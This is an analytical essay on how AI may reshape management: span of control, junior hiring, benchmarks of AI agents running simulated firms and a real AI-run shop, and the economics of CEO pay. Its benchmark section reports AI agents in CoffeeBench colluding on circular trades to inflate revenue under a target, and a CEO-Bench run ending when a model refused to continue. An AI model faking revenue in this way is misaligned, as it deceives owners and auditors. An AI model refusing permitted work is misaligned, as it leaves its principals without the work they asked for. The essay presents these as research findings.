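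In all four arrangements, Xu and colleagues find that the span of control narrows before it widens. In the earlier example, a firm has 100 workers and ten managers. If AI does the easier half of the work, and checking and correcting it takes 40% of the time that half used to take, the firm needs 70 workers. As many hard questions come up as before, so the firm still needs ten managers, and the span falls from ten workers per manager to seven. The firm needs far fewer managers only later, when better AI leads it to hire workers who know more and ask fewer questions. Xu and colleagues conclude that a firm that removes managers early may lack people to check AI's work when it most needs them.

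This fits the payroll data, in which junior employment has fallen while senior employment has held up. But Xu and colleagues knew of those findings and offer their model partly to explain them, so the fit is not an independent test of the model.

*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) considers how many workers one manager could eventually oversee. Farach, who works at Microsoft, divides the time a manager spends on each worker into two parts. AI can reduce routine coordination almost to nothing, but not the time for consequential decisions that nobody can easily test first, such as whether a newspaper should run a contested story. If each worker takes a tenth of a manager's time today, and a fifth of that goes on such decisions, one manager can oversee at most 50 workers. If no such decisions remain, there is no limit. Farach assumes the minimum time these decisions take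 rather than measuring it, and it could fall if AI became better at making them.

In Banerjee and Singh's model (*The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, 2026), AI flattens hierarchies and puts middle managers at particular risk. This result follows from the assumption that, as tasks require more skill, the cost of AI rises no faster than the cost of people. That assumption could fail where difficult tasks need a great deal of computing power.

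### Have firms removed layers?

Ewens and Giroud measured layers directly, using online résumés from millions of employees at more than 3,100 listed American companies between 2016 and 2023. They ranked the jobs in each company by how people moved between them. If many people move from one job to another and few move back, the second job probably ranks higher. If moves in both directions are common, the two probably share a layer. The average company had ten layers. Hierarchies became flatter over the period, and companies reduced their layers after adopting AI.

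Most of those years came before ChatGPT, so the result mainly concerns older kinds of AI. The cause is also uncertain. Ewens and Giroud found that companies facing greater threats from competitors had flatter hierarchies, and the same threats might push a company to adopt AI. Flatter companies are not necessarily better, since companies with more layers were more profitable on average despite higher overheads.

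Ordinary office software may have had a similar effect. According to *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, firms that adopted software for coordinating work hired fewer managers per non-manager than other firms. This supports the idea that firms need fewer managers when teams need less supervision, though the software was not generative AI.

More recent Gallup figures, reported by Harter, show that the average American manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024 and nearly 50% more than in 2013. Most of the rise since 2013 had happened by 2024. *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026) overstates that rise as nearly a doubling. The median has stayed at five or six, and the average rose because of a small number of very large teams. Only 13% of managers have 25 or more reports, while 37% have fewer than five. The figures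 do not show whether AI enlarged the very large teams.

Job advertisements suggest that demand has grown for people near the top. Ide and Talamàs cite a study by Berger and colleagues, who found that after ChatGPT's release, postings fell for white-collar jobs requiring little knowledge and rose for those requiring a lot, including executive jobs. Like the junior hiring data, this comparison starts just when interest rates were rising.

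The payroll and Gallup data can both be right because they cover different groups of people. A senior engineer who checks AI-written code but has no direct reports is an expert in Xu and colleagues' model, but Gallup would not count her as a manager. A firm could hire fewer juniors and keep its senior engineers but still dismiss their managers.

Several well-known companies say they are removing layers of middle management. Nolan (2025), in *AI is already upending the corporate org chart*, names Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey as examples. AlgeriaTech's *The Prediction That Became Reality* reports that Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in late 2025 and announced another 16,000 cuts in January 2026. Those totals include many jobs that did not involve managing anyone, so they do not show how many layers Amazon removed.

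Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, cut about 20% of its staff in 2026 while reporting record revenue. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, as saying that most of those who left were "measurers", by which he meant middle managers and people in finance, legal work and internal audit. He said the company had kept its engineers and had a record number of vacancies. This is better evidence than a vague announcement because Prince said which kinds of work the company wanted less of. However, it is the company's own account of its layoffs, and it does not separate managers from the other staff who left.

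Meta has gone further in one new division, for applied AI engineering, where Lichtenberg reports 50 employees for each manager. A span that wide works in Garicano's model only if few questions reach the manager. If a firm gives her 25 workers who still solve only half of their problems, she receives 12.5 questions in a period when she has time for five. She can answer hastily, leave some unanswered or approve whatever an AI system suggests. In the last case, she keeps her post but loses decisions to the system, because overload has left her with formal authority but little real authority.

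Consultancies' surveys make the change look larger than the measurements do. Goldman cites a Korn Ferry survey of 15,000 professionals in which about 41% said their companies had trimmed management layers in the previous year. That figure doesn't show how many posts the companies cut or whether AI was the reason. Deloitte argues that AI makes traditional layers "optional, if not obsolete", and supports this with a survey in which a third of organisations said they were using AI to transform core processes deeply. But a company can transform a process without removing a layer of management. Korn Ferry and Deloitte also both sell advice on reorganisation.

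O'Reilly, a technology publisher, cites a 2026 survey of 600 engineering leaders as a sign that management roles are not yet contracting. But more than half of the respondents were engineering managers, and a survey of people who still have such jobs can miss those who lost them. Goldman's description of the trend as "far from mainstream" is probably fair. Some firms, mostly in technology, have removed managers, but nobody has shown that generative AI has reduced the number of managers across the economy.

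### Who becomes a senior manager?

Since juniors learn by practice, firms that stop hiring them may later have nobody to promote to manager. For this reason, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, called replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard."

Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, a paper for a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, model this career ladder. Juniors and seniors do the same kind of task, but seniors do more of it. Each period some seniors leave, and some juniors learn enough to replace them. For the number of seniors to stay constant, the firm needs

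juniors per senior = share of seniors who leave / share of juniors who move up

For example, if 10% of seniors leave each year and 4% of juniors move up, a firm with 100 seniors needs 250 juniors. Productivity doesn't affect this ratio, so AI that makes everyone more productive reduces the number of people the firm needs but leaves it a pyramid, with 2.5 juniors per senior in the long run. But if AI helped juniors learn faster, so that 12% moved up each year, the firm would need only 83 of them, fewer than its seniors. Friebel and colleagues call this shape a diamond.

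The immediate effect on juniors is harsher than the long-run effect. Suppose a firm has 250 juniors who complete one task each and 100 seniors who complete two each, for a total of 450 tasks. AI then makes everyone 20% more productive. The seniors now complete 240 tasks, and the remaining 210 need only 175 juniors, 30% fewer than before. As seniors leave, the firm hires juniors again until it has about 83 seniors and 208 juniors, in the old ratio. Part of the recent fall in junior hiring could be temporary in this way. But the model fixes the number of tasks and assumes that people still do all of them with AI's help, so it does not cover AI that does junior work on its own.

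Graduates who look for work during the freeze do not benefit from the recovery. Friebel and colleagues call them a "lost cohort", because they miss the years in which they would have learned. The next cohort may benefit from the resulting shortage of seniors. If a firm cuts junior hiring deeply enough, it can swing between too many seniors and too few, but only if turnover is rapid. In their simulation of such swings after a rise in productivity, 41% of seniors leave in each period. With the slower turnover in the example, a senior would have to do the work of more than 22 juniors before the number of seniors began to swing.

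AI could also slow learning. Friebel and colleagues cite research in which students with unrestricted access to AI did better work while they had it but did worse in exams after they lost it. If junior analysts relied on AI in the same way and only 3% moved up each year, the firm would need 333 juniors for every 100 seniors, at a time when many firms are hiring fewer juniors. Giving each manager more reports could add to the problem, since a manager with twelve reports has half as much time to teach each one as a manager with six.

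A firm has a weaker reason to prevent this if it can hire seniors from its competitors. In the basic version of the model, seniors from outside are as good as those the firm trained, so cutting juniors today does not reduce its own later profits. But if seniors need knowledge specific to the firm, such as its clients and systems, outsiders can't fully replace the people it failed to train, and the firm loses value.

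If it takes ten years to turn a graduate into a senior manager, the graduates whom firms do not hire in 2026 will be missing from the supply of senior managers in 2036. A firm that cuts junior hiring now is in effect betting that AI will be able to do senior work by then. If AI cannot, the firm will have to compete for experienced people with every other firm that made the same choice. Today's senior managers are unlikely to suffer from this shortage, and it may raise their pay.

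## Tests of AI systems that run companies

Tests such as GDPval are little help in judging whether AI could do senior managers' work, because they consist of separate tasks with clear instructions. Directing a firm differs from such tasks in at least four ways. Executives have to choose goals, such as how much profit to give up now for growth later. They act on partial information, since they can't see what customers would pay or what rivals are planning. The results of a decision may take months to arrive, by which time much else has changed. And executives need the cooperation of employees, suppliers and investors who have their own interests.

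Researchers have built simulated companies to test AI agents on some of these demands, and one startup has opened a real shop to do the same. Most of the simulations test how an agent handles partial information and delay. They usually fix the goal in advance, and few include anyone whose cooperation the agent has to win.

### CEO-Bench

Researchers at Princeton University published CEO-Bench in June 2026. In this test, an AI agent runs a fictional software company, NovaMind, for 500 simulated days. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, NovaMind starts with $1 million and no customers, and it goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. The agent's score is the cash left at the end.

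The agent has 34 tools and a database of 19 tables, and it writes its own code to use them. It sets prices, advertising, research spending, computing capacity and customer support, negotiates with large customers and can post on a simulated social network. The agent can't see how satisfied the 26 groups of customers are or what they would pay, so it has to infer this from cancellations and complaints. It pays most costs immediately, but subscribers pay only on billing dates, and research projects take days or weeks. Competitors raise customers' expectations, and the simulated economy goes through booms and slumps.

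The researchers ran each model three times and reported its best run. In July they revised the results, which changed the main finding:

| | Best final balance, June | Best final balance, July | Runs that ended in bankruptcy, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
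| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | $15.76 million | – |

In June three models beat a simple program that follows fixed rules, and in July none did. The program's balance was the same both times, so the simulated world probably didn't change. The difference probably comes from how the researchers ran the models. The June result for Fable 5 was already doubtful, because one of its runs ended early when the model refused to continue, and Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests in the other two. Of the 16 models in the July results, nine avoided bankruptcy at least once but never finished with as much money as they started with, and four went bankrupt every time.

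The rule-based program uses no language model. It keeps prices and usage limits fixed, spends steadily on one group of customers and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. The program had two advantages over the agents that lost to it. The researchers tried 24 versions of it over the full 500 days in the same simulated world and reported the best one, so they chose its settings with hindsight. The program also knew which advertising channel worked best for its customers, while the agents had to work this out from sales records. A human manager who was new to NovaMind would have had neither advantage. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a steady plan works well for NovaMind than that AI manages the company worse than a person would.

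The researchers also estimate, very roughly, that the best possible management would have produced $2.2 billion. They scaled this down from a figure that assumed every large customer would sign and nobody would leave over an unresolved complaint, so the estimate is a poor guide to what a human executive could achieve.

Agents failed in different ways. Some grew their companies and then lost the gains. In its best run in the July results, GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million partway through and $33,000 at the end. Others became too cautious. Claude Opus 4.7 responded to setbacks by cutting spending to protect its cash, and its company survived two of three runs but barely grew. The weakest agents misread the data. For each group of customers, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash put less than a fifth of their advertising money into the channel that worked best, which is worse than choosing at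 random.

Fable 5 did better partly because it kept spending before it saw any return. In its best run, the company's cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30, then grew to $12.63 million. An owner who judged the agent on its first month would have replaced it. Delayed returns were only part of the difficulty. When the researchers cut the simulation to 50 days and told the agents so, no model in the July results finished with more than its starting cash.

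The bankruptcies would matter less to an investor with many holdings than to a founder whose whole fortune is in one company, so the investor might hand a firm to AI sooner. If a bankrupt company is worth nothing, an investor who had put a total of $3 million into three companies like NovaMind, all run by GPT-5.6 Sol, would have ended with $11.31 million despite losing two of them. A founder with everything in one such company would have had a two-in-three chance of losing it all, though three runs are too few to trust those odds.

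Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. The model usage in Fable 5's best run cost about $265, for 500 days of management.

### Newer models in a shared market

The newest model in the July results for CEO-Bench is GPT-5.6 Sol. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), published in September, tested the later GPT-6 Astra in a different simulation. Eight companies start with the same resources, including $500,000 in cash, and sell to the same customers for 500 days. Each company has its own AI chief executive, which revises prices, purchasing, marketing, research and capacity every seven days. The AI can see its company's records and public market information, but not rivals' private records. A company's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus its starting value.

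Only three of the eight models made money on average. Astra gained about $117,000, Sol $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,000. A rule-based chief executive lost $47,000, and the other five models lost between $115,000 and $435,000. Unlike the program in CEO-Bench, the rule-based chief executive came from a search in separate simulated markets, so beating it is more impressive. However, Yan and colleagues chose it in markets with nine firms and used it in markets with eight.

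The researchers also measured how each model affected its competitors. They replaced one AI chief executive at a time with the rule, kept the other seven in place and ran the market again. Compared with the rule, Sol improved its own company's result by about $132,000 and reduced its seven rivals' combined result by $221,000. Astra improved its own company's result by $116,000 and its rivals' combined result by $350,000. Sol won more orders by spending heavily on marketing and capacity, while Astra kept cutting stock and capacity it did not need. Shareholders in Sol's company would have had no reason to object, although much of its gain came at other firms' expense.

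These averages come from only three versions of the market, and the effects on particular rivals varied widely between runs. When AI ran all eight companies, they lost money as a group in all three versions. The models may have managed badly, or the market may have been too small for eight firms.

### A strategy game that students have also played

CEO-Bench and CEO Arena have no human players, but *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) used a game for which human results already existed. The game, Back Bay Battery, is a common business school exercise. The player runs a battery company for eight periods and divides its research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80% of revenue at first, and a new one. Spending on the new technology reduces profit now but may secure the company's future.

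The researchers gave the game to 34 language models and hid identifying details, in case the models had read about it in training. The score combined total profit, total revenue and revenue from the new technology at the end of the game. For comparison, the researchers collected the past results of 249 MBA students at a leading American business school.

Early models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did badly, but later ones improved until several beat the students' average. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all released in the second half of 2025, scored below both the earlier models and the students, although they were better at mathematics, science and coding.

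Allen and McDonald attribute part of the decline to a preference for the established business. The newer models earned high profits but invested too little in the new technology. Whether that counts as bad management depends on the owner's goal. An owner who planned to sell the company soon might prefer the higher profit, and the newer models would have scored better if the test had given profit more weight. But if an AI system favours the established business regardless of what the owner wants, a firm that lets it set strategy could do well for years and then lose its market to a rival.

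Scores on this game also fell while METR's time horizons for software tasks kept lengthening, so progress on other tests is not a safe basis for inferring skill in management. However, every model in the study is now about a year old or more, and the newest OpenAI model came first in CEO Arena. MBA students are also not experienced executives, and a classroom game doesn't affect their careers.

### Suppliers, advisers and fraud

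Other simulations focus more on dealing with people, who are simulated by software. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by the startup Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. The score is the average final balance over five runs. Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in a year, but it calculated this figure rather than measuring it by having people play.

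A simulated supplier can also be too easy to persuade. The Decoder reports that the Princeton researchers did not use a language model to play NovaMind's customers because they thought a supplier played by AI in Vending-Bench could reward an agent for making unrealistic promises. They used fixed rules instead, which solve that problem but leave out most of what makes real negotiations difficult.

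*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) introduces another benchmark called CEO-Bench, unrelated to the Princeton one. The model plays a chief executive who must reallocate a company's resources after hearing conflicting advice from other senior managers. This is closer to the politics of a large firm, where the head of a declining division may exaggerate its prospects to protect its budget. But the advisers are not separate AI agents with their own private information, so they can't form alliances or hold back bad news. The companies are invented, and there are no human results for comparison.

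*CoffeeBench* (2026), by the AI company Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, simulates a coffee supply chain in which six AI agents act as the farmers, roasters and retailers. They negotiate and trade for 90 simulated days, each trying to earn as much as it can. The researchers also gave agents a revenue target, to see whether pressure would lead them to falsify their accounts. Some pairs of models then agreed on circular trades. One agent proposed that two rival companies sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could record more revenue, and the other accepted.

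Suppose two roasters sell each other the same beans for $10,000. Each records $10,000 in revenue, but neither has earned anything. This fraud is not unique to AI, since human managers have committed it too. But it makes the choice of goal more important, because a board that gives an AI agent a crude target, such as revenue, could see the target met while the business gains nothing.

### A shop in San Francisco

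In April 2026 Andon Labs also opened a real shop, a small store in San Francisco called Andon Market, with an AI agent as the manager. The agent, Luna, runs on Anthropic's Claude models. According to press reports collected in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the founders signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card, internet access and the task of opening a shop. Luna hires employees, deals with vendors, tracks deliveries and takes customers' orders over a telephone at the counter. Human clerks do the physical work.

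In September a reporter from the news site SFGate found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon. Its stock included board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers. When he tried to buy an Olipop soda, Luna told him that the shop did not sell lollipops. Luna also kept asking a clerk to remove a built-in electrical cover that it had mistaken for a loose coaster. By then $60,000 of the budget was left, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI.

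The shop attracted most attention in August, when an employee Luna had hired lost their job after being late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written, and someone had to remind it. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal. People reviewed the decision and carried it out, which headlines about an AI firing a person leave out.

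People therefore kept formal authority over the dismissal. Whether Luna had real authority depends on whether they would have rejected a bad recommendation. This case doesn't show whether they would have, because most managers would probably have dismissed someone who was late for three shifts in four.

Luna has the title of manager, but one clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store", and compared Luna to an AI with a checklist. He also called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility over time off, but when it tells him to check something in the back room, he sometimes ignores it so as not to leave the shop unattended. Executives need employees who carry out good instructions and question bad ones, and Luna seems to depend heavily on a clerk who does both.

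Luna has since moved to a newer model. A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published on December 2, shows a screen in the shop displaying "Claude Fable 5.2" and the sum $26,247.21. The screen does not label the sum, which could equally be total sales or what remains of the budget. If it is the remaining budget, the shop has spent about $34,000 more since September.

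The shop is weak evidence about AI management in general. It is one business, many new shops lose money under human managers, and Andon Labs has no similar shop with a human manager for comparison. Andon Labs also benefits from publicity whether or not the shop makes a profit. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop except marketing. In September Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business to AI agents with access to email, telephone, banking and a web browser. Pion is still a research preview with a waiting list.

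### What carries over to a large firm

Set against the four demands, the tests cover partial information and delay much better than goals and cooperation:

| Test | Who sets the goal | What the agent can't see | Time span | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench (Princeton) | Researchers | Customers' budgets and satisfaction | 500 simulated days | Customers that follow fixed rules |
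| CEO Arena | Researchers | Rivals' records and future demand | 500 simulated days | Customers that follow fixed rules |
| Back Bay Battery | Researchers, with three outcomes to balance | How the new technology will develop | Eight periods | Nobody's |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Andon Labs | Which suppliers are honest | One simulated year | Simulated suppliers and customers |
| *CoffeeBench* | Researchers | Other firms' plans | 90 simulated days | Other AI agents |
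| Andon Market | Andon Labs | What passers-by will buy | Since April 2026 | Real employees, vendors and customers |

The simulations also limit what an agent can decide. The Princeton researchers cite Steve Jobs as an example of the skill they want to measure. He returned to Apple in 1997, when it was 90 days from bankruptcy, and cut its products to four types of computer. An agent at NovaMind could not do anything similar. The simulation reduces the product to a quality score, because the researchers found no reliable way to judge ideas for changing it. They also left out fundraising, security and legal compliance. The agent's job is therefore closer to that of a manager who sets prices and budgets for an existing product than to that of a chief executive who decides what the company should sell.

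Simulations also leave out some of the ways real people behave. Before the shop, Andon Labs helped to set up a vending machine run by AI, and *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock. NovaMind's simulated customers can complain or leave, but they can't invent a story to get something for nothing. A chief executive faces far more skilful manipulators, including rivals, suppliers and colleagues who want her job.

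A board considering delegating decisions to AI needs to know whether AI would do better than its present executives, with or without AI's help. None of these tests makes either comparison, though the Back Bay Battery study comes closest, using students instead of executives. Comparing AI with a theoretical maximum or a fixed rule isn't enough, because AI could fall short of the maximum and still outperform the present management, or beat the rule by less than any competent manager could.

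The software around a model can change the result as much as the model does. When the Princeton researchers ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through Claude Code and Codex, two popular AI coding programs, both models acted less often and earned less than with the researchers' own simple set-up. So a low score may mean that nobody has yet built suitable software for the job. Models also change faster than researchers can publish. Most of the models in Allen and McDonald's article were already out of date when it appeared in March 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since the July results for CEO-Bench.

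On present evidence, AI agents can make a long series of routine business decisions cheaply and sometimes profitably, but not reliably enough for an owner to let them run a company unsupervised. That puts people who manage prices, stock and advertising at more risk than chief executives, who choose goals and deal with people, work that these tests barely cover.

A retail chain with 200 similar shops could run a much better test. It could choose 100 at random, let AI set their prices, stock and staffing for a year, and leave the other 100 to their managers, who could use AI for advice. The difference in profit would directly estimate the value of delegating these decisions to AI in that business. The test would not cover decisions about the whole chain, such as whether to enter a new country, because a company makes too few of them to compare averages.

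## What a better chief executive is worth to a firm

A popular argument for replacing chief executives with AI is that they cost so much. In *CEOs are hugely expensive. Why not automate them?*, published in the British magazine *New Statesman*, Dunn (2023) argued that if one job costs as much as thousands of workers, it is the prime candidate for automation. Landymore (2026), in *New AI Designed to Replace CEOs*, describes OpenExecutive, a system designed to take over the functions of a chief executive and perhaps of other senior managers.

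A firm that replaced its chief executive with AI would save what it pays her. It would also get different decisions, which could be better or worse. At a large firm, the decisions matter far more than the pay.

### What a firm would save on pay

Randall (2026), in *S&P 500 CEO pay hits $17.5M as equity awards reshape executive compensation*, reports figures from the Conference Board, a business research group. In 2026 the median chief executive in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, received $17.5 million. Among companies with revenue of at least $50 billion, the median was $23.6 million, which is less than 0.05% of revenue. If a company with $50 billion in revenue makes a 10% profit, cutting its costs by 1% would save $450 million, 19 times as much as abolishing the chief executive's job. Little of the saving from abolishing the job would be cash, because salary makes up only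 8% of the package at companies this large and most of the rest is shares.

The comparison with workers' pay is also less dramatic than Dunn's. BNN Bloomberg's *S&P 500 CEO pay jumps to record as Musk-inspired compensation plans spread* (2026) gives figures from the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation. Excluding Elon Musk's pay at Tesla, the average S&P 500 chief executive received $22.8 million in 2025, or 312 times as much as a worker. A company with 100,000 employees would save about as much by dismissing 312 of them as by no longer paying its chief executive.

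Musk's pay is an exception. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a share plan for him that the company valued at $158 billion. He has to meet targets to receive all of it, so shareholders would expect to gain from replacing him only if they thought an AI system could do about as well.

The argument from pay is stronger for small listed companies. Randall reports median chief executive pay of $3.4 million at companies with less than $100 million in revenue, so a typical one spends more than 3.4% of its revenue on that pay. Saving most of it could noticeably raise the company's profit.

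### Why small differences in talent earn large differences in pay

In Gabaix and Landier's model (*Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, 2008), an executive with talent T raises the value of a firm of size S by C × T × S, where C measures how much talent matters. An executive whose decisions add 0.1% to a firm's value is worth $10 million to a $10 billion firm and $100 million to a $100 billion firm. The larger firm can always outbid the smaller one for her, so the best executive ends up at the largest firm, the second best at the second largest, and so on. At each rank, the extra pay for a slightly better executive equals the extra value she would create at that firm. Tiny differences in talent can produce large differences in pay because the top firms are so big.

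Nobody can observe talent directly, so Gabaix and Landier infer it from pay. In 2004 the 250th-largest American firm was worth about $25 billion, counting shares and debt, and they put its chief executive's pay at $8.34 million. They then ask how much the firm would gain if it could have the best executive in the economy for a year at no extra salary. With their preferred settings, the gain as a share of the firm's value is

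(1/β − 1) × (1 − 250^(−β)) × pay / firm value

β describes how evenly talent is spread among top executives. Pay rises roughly with the cube root of a firm's size, so a firm eight times as large pays about twice as much, which implies that β is about 2/3. The gain from replacing the 250th executive with the best is then 0.5 × 0.975 × 0.00033, or about 0.016%. That is only $4 million for a $25 billion firm, which would lose money on the hire because the best executive earns about $44 million more than the 250th.

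For a $500 billion firm, 0.016% is $80 million a year, more than three times the $23.6 million package. The same arithmetic undermines the argument that firms would replace chief executives to save their pay. If an AI system cost nothing but its decisions lowered the firm's value by more than 0.005%, the firm would lose more than the $23.6 million it saved.

The $80 million is the difference between the 250th-best executive and the best. A $500 billion firm would rank about 12th at 2004 firm sizes, so in the model it would already employ about the 12th-best executive. By the same formula, replacing that executive with the best would add only about $9 million. An AI system would have to be better than any human executive to be worth much more than that, and a model fitted to human pay can't show how much better AI might become.

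Executives could lose a great deal even if firms gained little. If any firm could cheaply rent an AI system that did the whole job as well as the best executive, the 250th firm would gain $4 million from better decisions. Its executive could lose most of her $8.34 million in pay because her skill would no longer be scarce.

The model fits recent decades fairly well. Between 1980 and 2003, both chief executives' pay and the value of large American firms rose about sixfold. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* that pay also followed firm value through the financial crisis. Between 2007 and 2009, firm value fell by 17% and pay fell by 28%, and then both recovered. But Gabaix and Landier cite research showing that pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970, and they don't explain why.

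Gabaix and Landier defend the 0.016% figure with an argument that relies on little of the model. If a $25 billion firm declines to hire an executive who would cost $25 million more, it must expect her to add less than 0.1% to its value. The argument assumes that the board is trying to maximise the firm's value. It also covers only the differences in talent that boards can see, and Gabaix and Landier accept that the true differences are larger.

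Share prices suggest a bigger effect. Schoar studied "recession CEOs", who began their careers during a recession, and found that firms' shares rose by an average of 1% more than expected in the three days around the appointment of one. A gain of 0.016% a year would add up to only 0.16% over ten years. The rise came when a recession CEO replaced someone who was not one, so part of it may reflect investors' relief that a particular predecessor had gone.

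### Executives who fall ill or change firms

A more direct approach is to see what happens to a firm when its chief executive is away. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) linked hospital records to the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms between 1996 and 2012. When a chief executive spent ten days in hospital, the firm's operating profitability fell by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average level. Investment also fell. The absence was usually much longer than the hospital stay. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those who were never in hospital.

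Poor results might have caused the illness instead, or chief executives might have put off treatment until business was quiet. Bennedsen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only illnesses that medical research does not link to stress, and again using only the deadliest diseases, for which nobody would delay treatment. The results were similar. The effect was about half as large when other senior managers, rather than the chief executive, went into hospital.

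The study's main limitation is that its firms were small and medium-sized, according to INSEAD (2020), Bennedsen's business school. The effects were larger in family firms and firms without a board. Like the American owners whose deaths cut their firms' profits so sharply, many of these executives probably did work that nobody else in the firm could do, whereas a giant company has deputies who can step in. The study also compares having a chief executive with temporarily not having one, which is a much bigger change than replacing a good one with a slightly better one. By itself, it provides little evidence about whether AI could fill the gap.

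In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed about 500 senior managers across about 600 large American firms between 1969 and 1999. Each manager had spent at least three years at two or more of the firms. They removed the effects of each firm's usual behaviour, the year and factors such as size, then tested whether what remained changed with the manager. If a firm made more acquisitions than usual under one manager, and so did her next firm, they attributed the pattern to her. Managers at the 75th percentile raised the return on assets by about 3 percentage points, and those at the 25th percentile lowered it by about as much. Differences between managers were especially large for acquisitions.

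Bertrand and Schoar do not claim that the managers caused these changes, because boards don't choose managers at random. A board that has already decided to expand may look for someone who likes buying companies. Bertrand and Schoar did find that policies changed after the manager arrived rather than before, but a board could have waited until she arrived to carry out its plan.

Later research has weakened the result considerably. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, repeated the analysis and mostly found smaller effects. When they randomly reassigned managers in the data to firms where those managers had never worked, the results were generally as strong as with the real data. The statistical method could therefore be producing much of the apparent effect. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, looked at departures unrelated to the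 firm's situation and found no unusual changes in policy afterwards. They did find large changes after other departures, which suggests that boards often choose a new direction and a new executive together.

The studies agree more about whether chief executives matter than about how much, and the estimates are least certain for large firms. Some chief executives also harm their firms. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, measured how share prices reacted when chief executives died. Some deaths lowered the firm's value, but others raised it, especially when the executive was old. The reactions also predicted changes in the firm's operating performance, so shareholders seem to have known which executives were doing harm. Even a mediocre replacement would have been better for those firms.

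### Pay as a sign of power

If shareholders knew that an executive was reducing the value of their firm, the board could have replaced her sooner. Bebchuk, Fried and Walker (2002) offer an explanation in *Managerial Power and Rent Extraction in the Design of Executive Compensation*. They argue that executives have influence over the directors who set their pay, so boards do not bargain with them at arm's length. This is contrary to the usual theory, which assumes that boards seek the best deal for shareholders. In their account, the main limit on pay is the outrage a package would provoke, so executives prefer forms of pay that hide its size or look like incentives.

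On this view, high pay is a poor measure of talent. Bebchuk and Fried argue that weaker incentives may cost shareholders more than the excess pay itself, since an executive who will be paid well anyway has less reason to improve the firm.

Gabaix and Landier reply that power can't plausibly explain the whole increase since 1980. If pay had risen sixfold only because executives became better at exploiting shareholders, the average chief executive would be taking about 80% of her pay improperly. They also compared firms using an index of shareholders' rights and takeover defences, which they admit is a noisy measure of governance. Firms that scored much worse on this index (by two standard deviations) paid their chief executives only 11.4% more.

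Both views can be partly right. In an extension of Gabaix and Landier's model, if 10% of firms pay twice as much as similar firms, competition for executives doubles pay at every firm. A few weak boards could therefore raise what careful boards have to pay. Fred Redmond, the AFL-CIO's secretary-treasurer, told Reuters that boards now use Musk's package as a reference for executive pay. If weak boards inflate pay this way, even the 0.016% talent gap that Gabaix and Landier infer from pay is an overestimate.

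According to Randall, only 15.6% of votes at Warner Bros. Discovery supported its chief executive's $165 million pay package. But such defeats are rare. Shareholders rejected pay packages in 1.1% of the votes that S&P 500 companies held on them in 2026. This may be because most packages are reasonable, or because dispersed shareholders seldom bother to fight them.

If executive pay mainly reflects competition, an executive has little protection once an AI system can do her job better, because the board will choose whatever raises the firm's value. If pay mainly reflects power, she can use the influence that raised her pay to keep her post, even if the board has the legal power to remove her. Firms with the weakest boards might then gain the most from replacing their executives but be the last to do it. An executive with that much influence might still welcome AI as an adviser and use it to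 replace her subordinates. She would keep her post even if AI gradually took over more of her decisions.

### Small gains and rare disasters

At a giant firm, a small improvement in decisions can justify a large effort. The $80 million from the earlier example would pay for a lot of computing and for hundreds of people to check the results. A firm worth $200 million would gain only $32,000 from the same 0.016% improvement, which would not pay for even one of those people. Small firms therefore have more reason to use AI to save on pay, while giant firms have more reason to use it to improve decisions.

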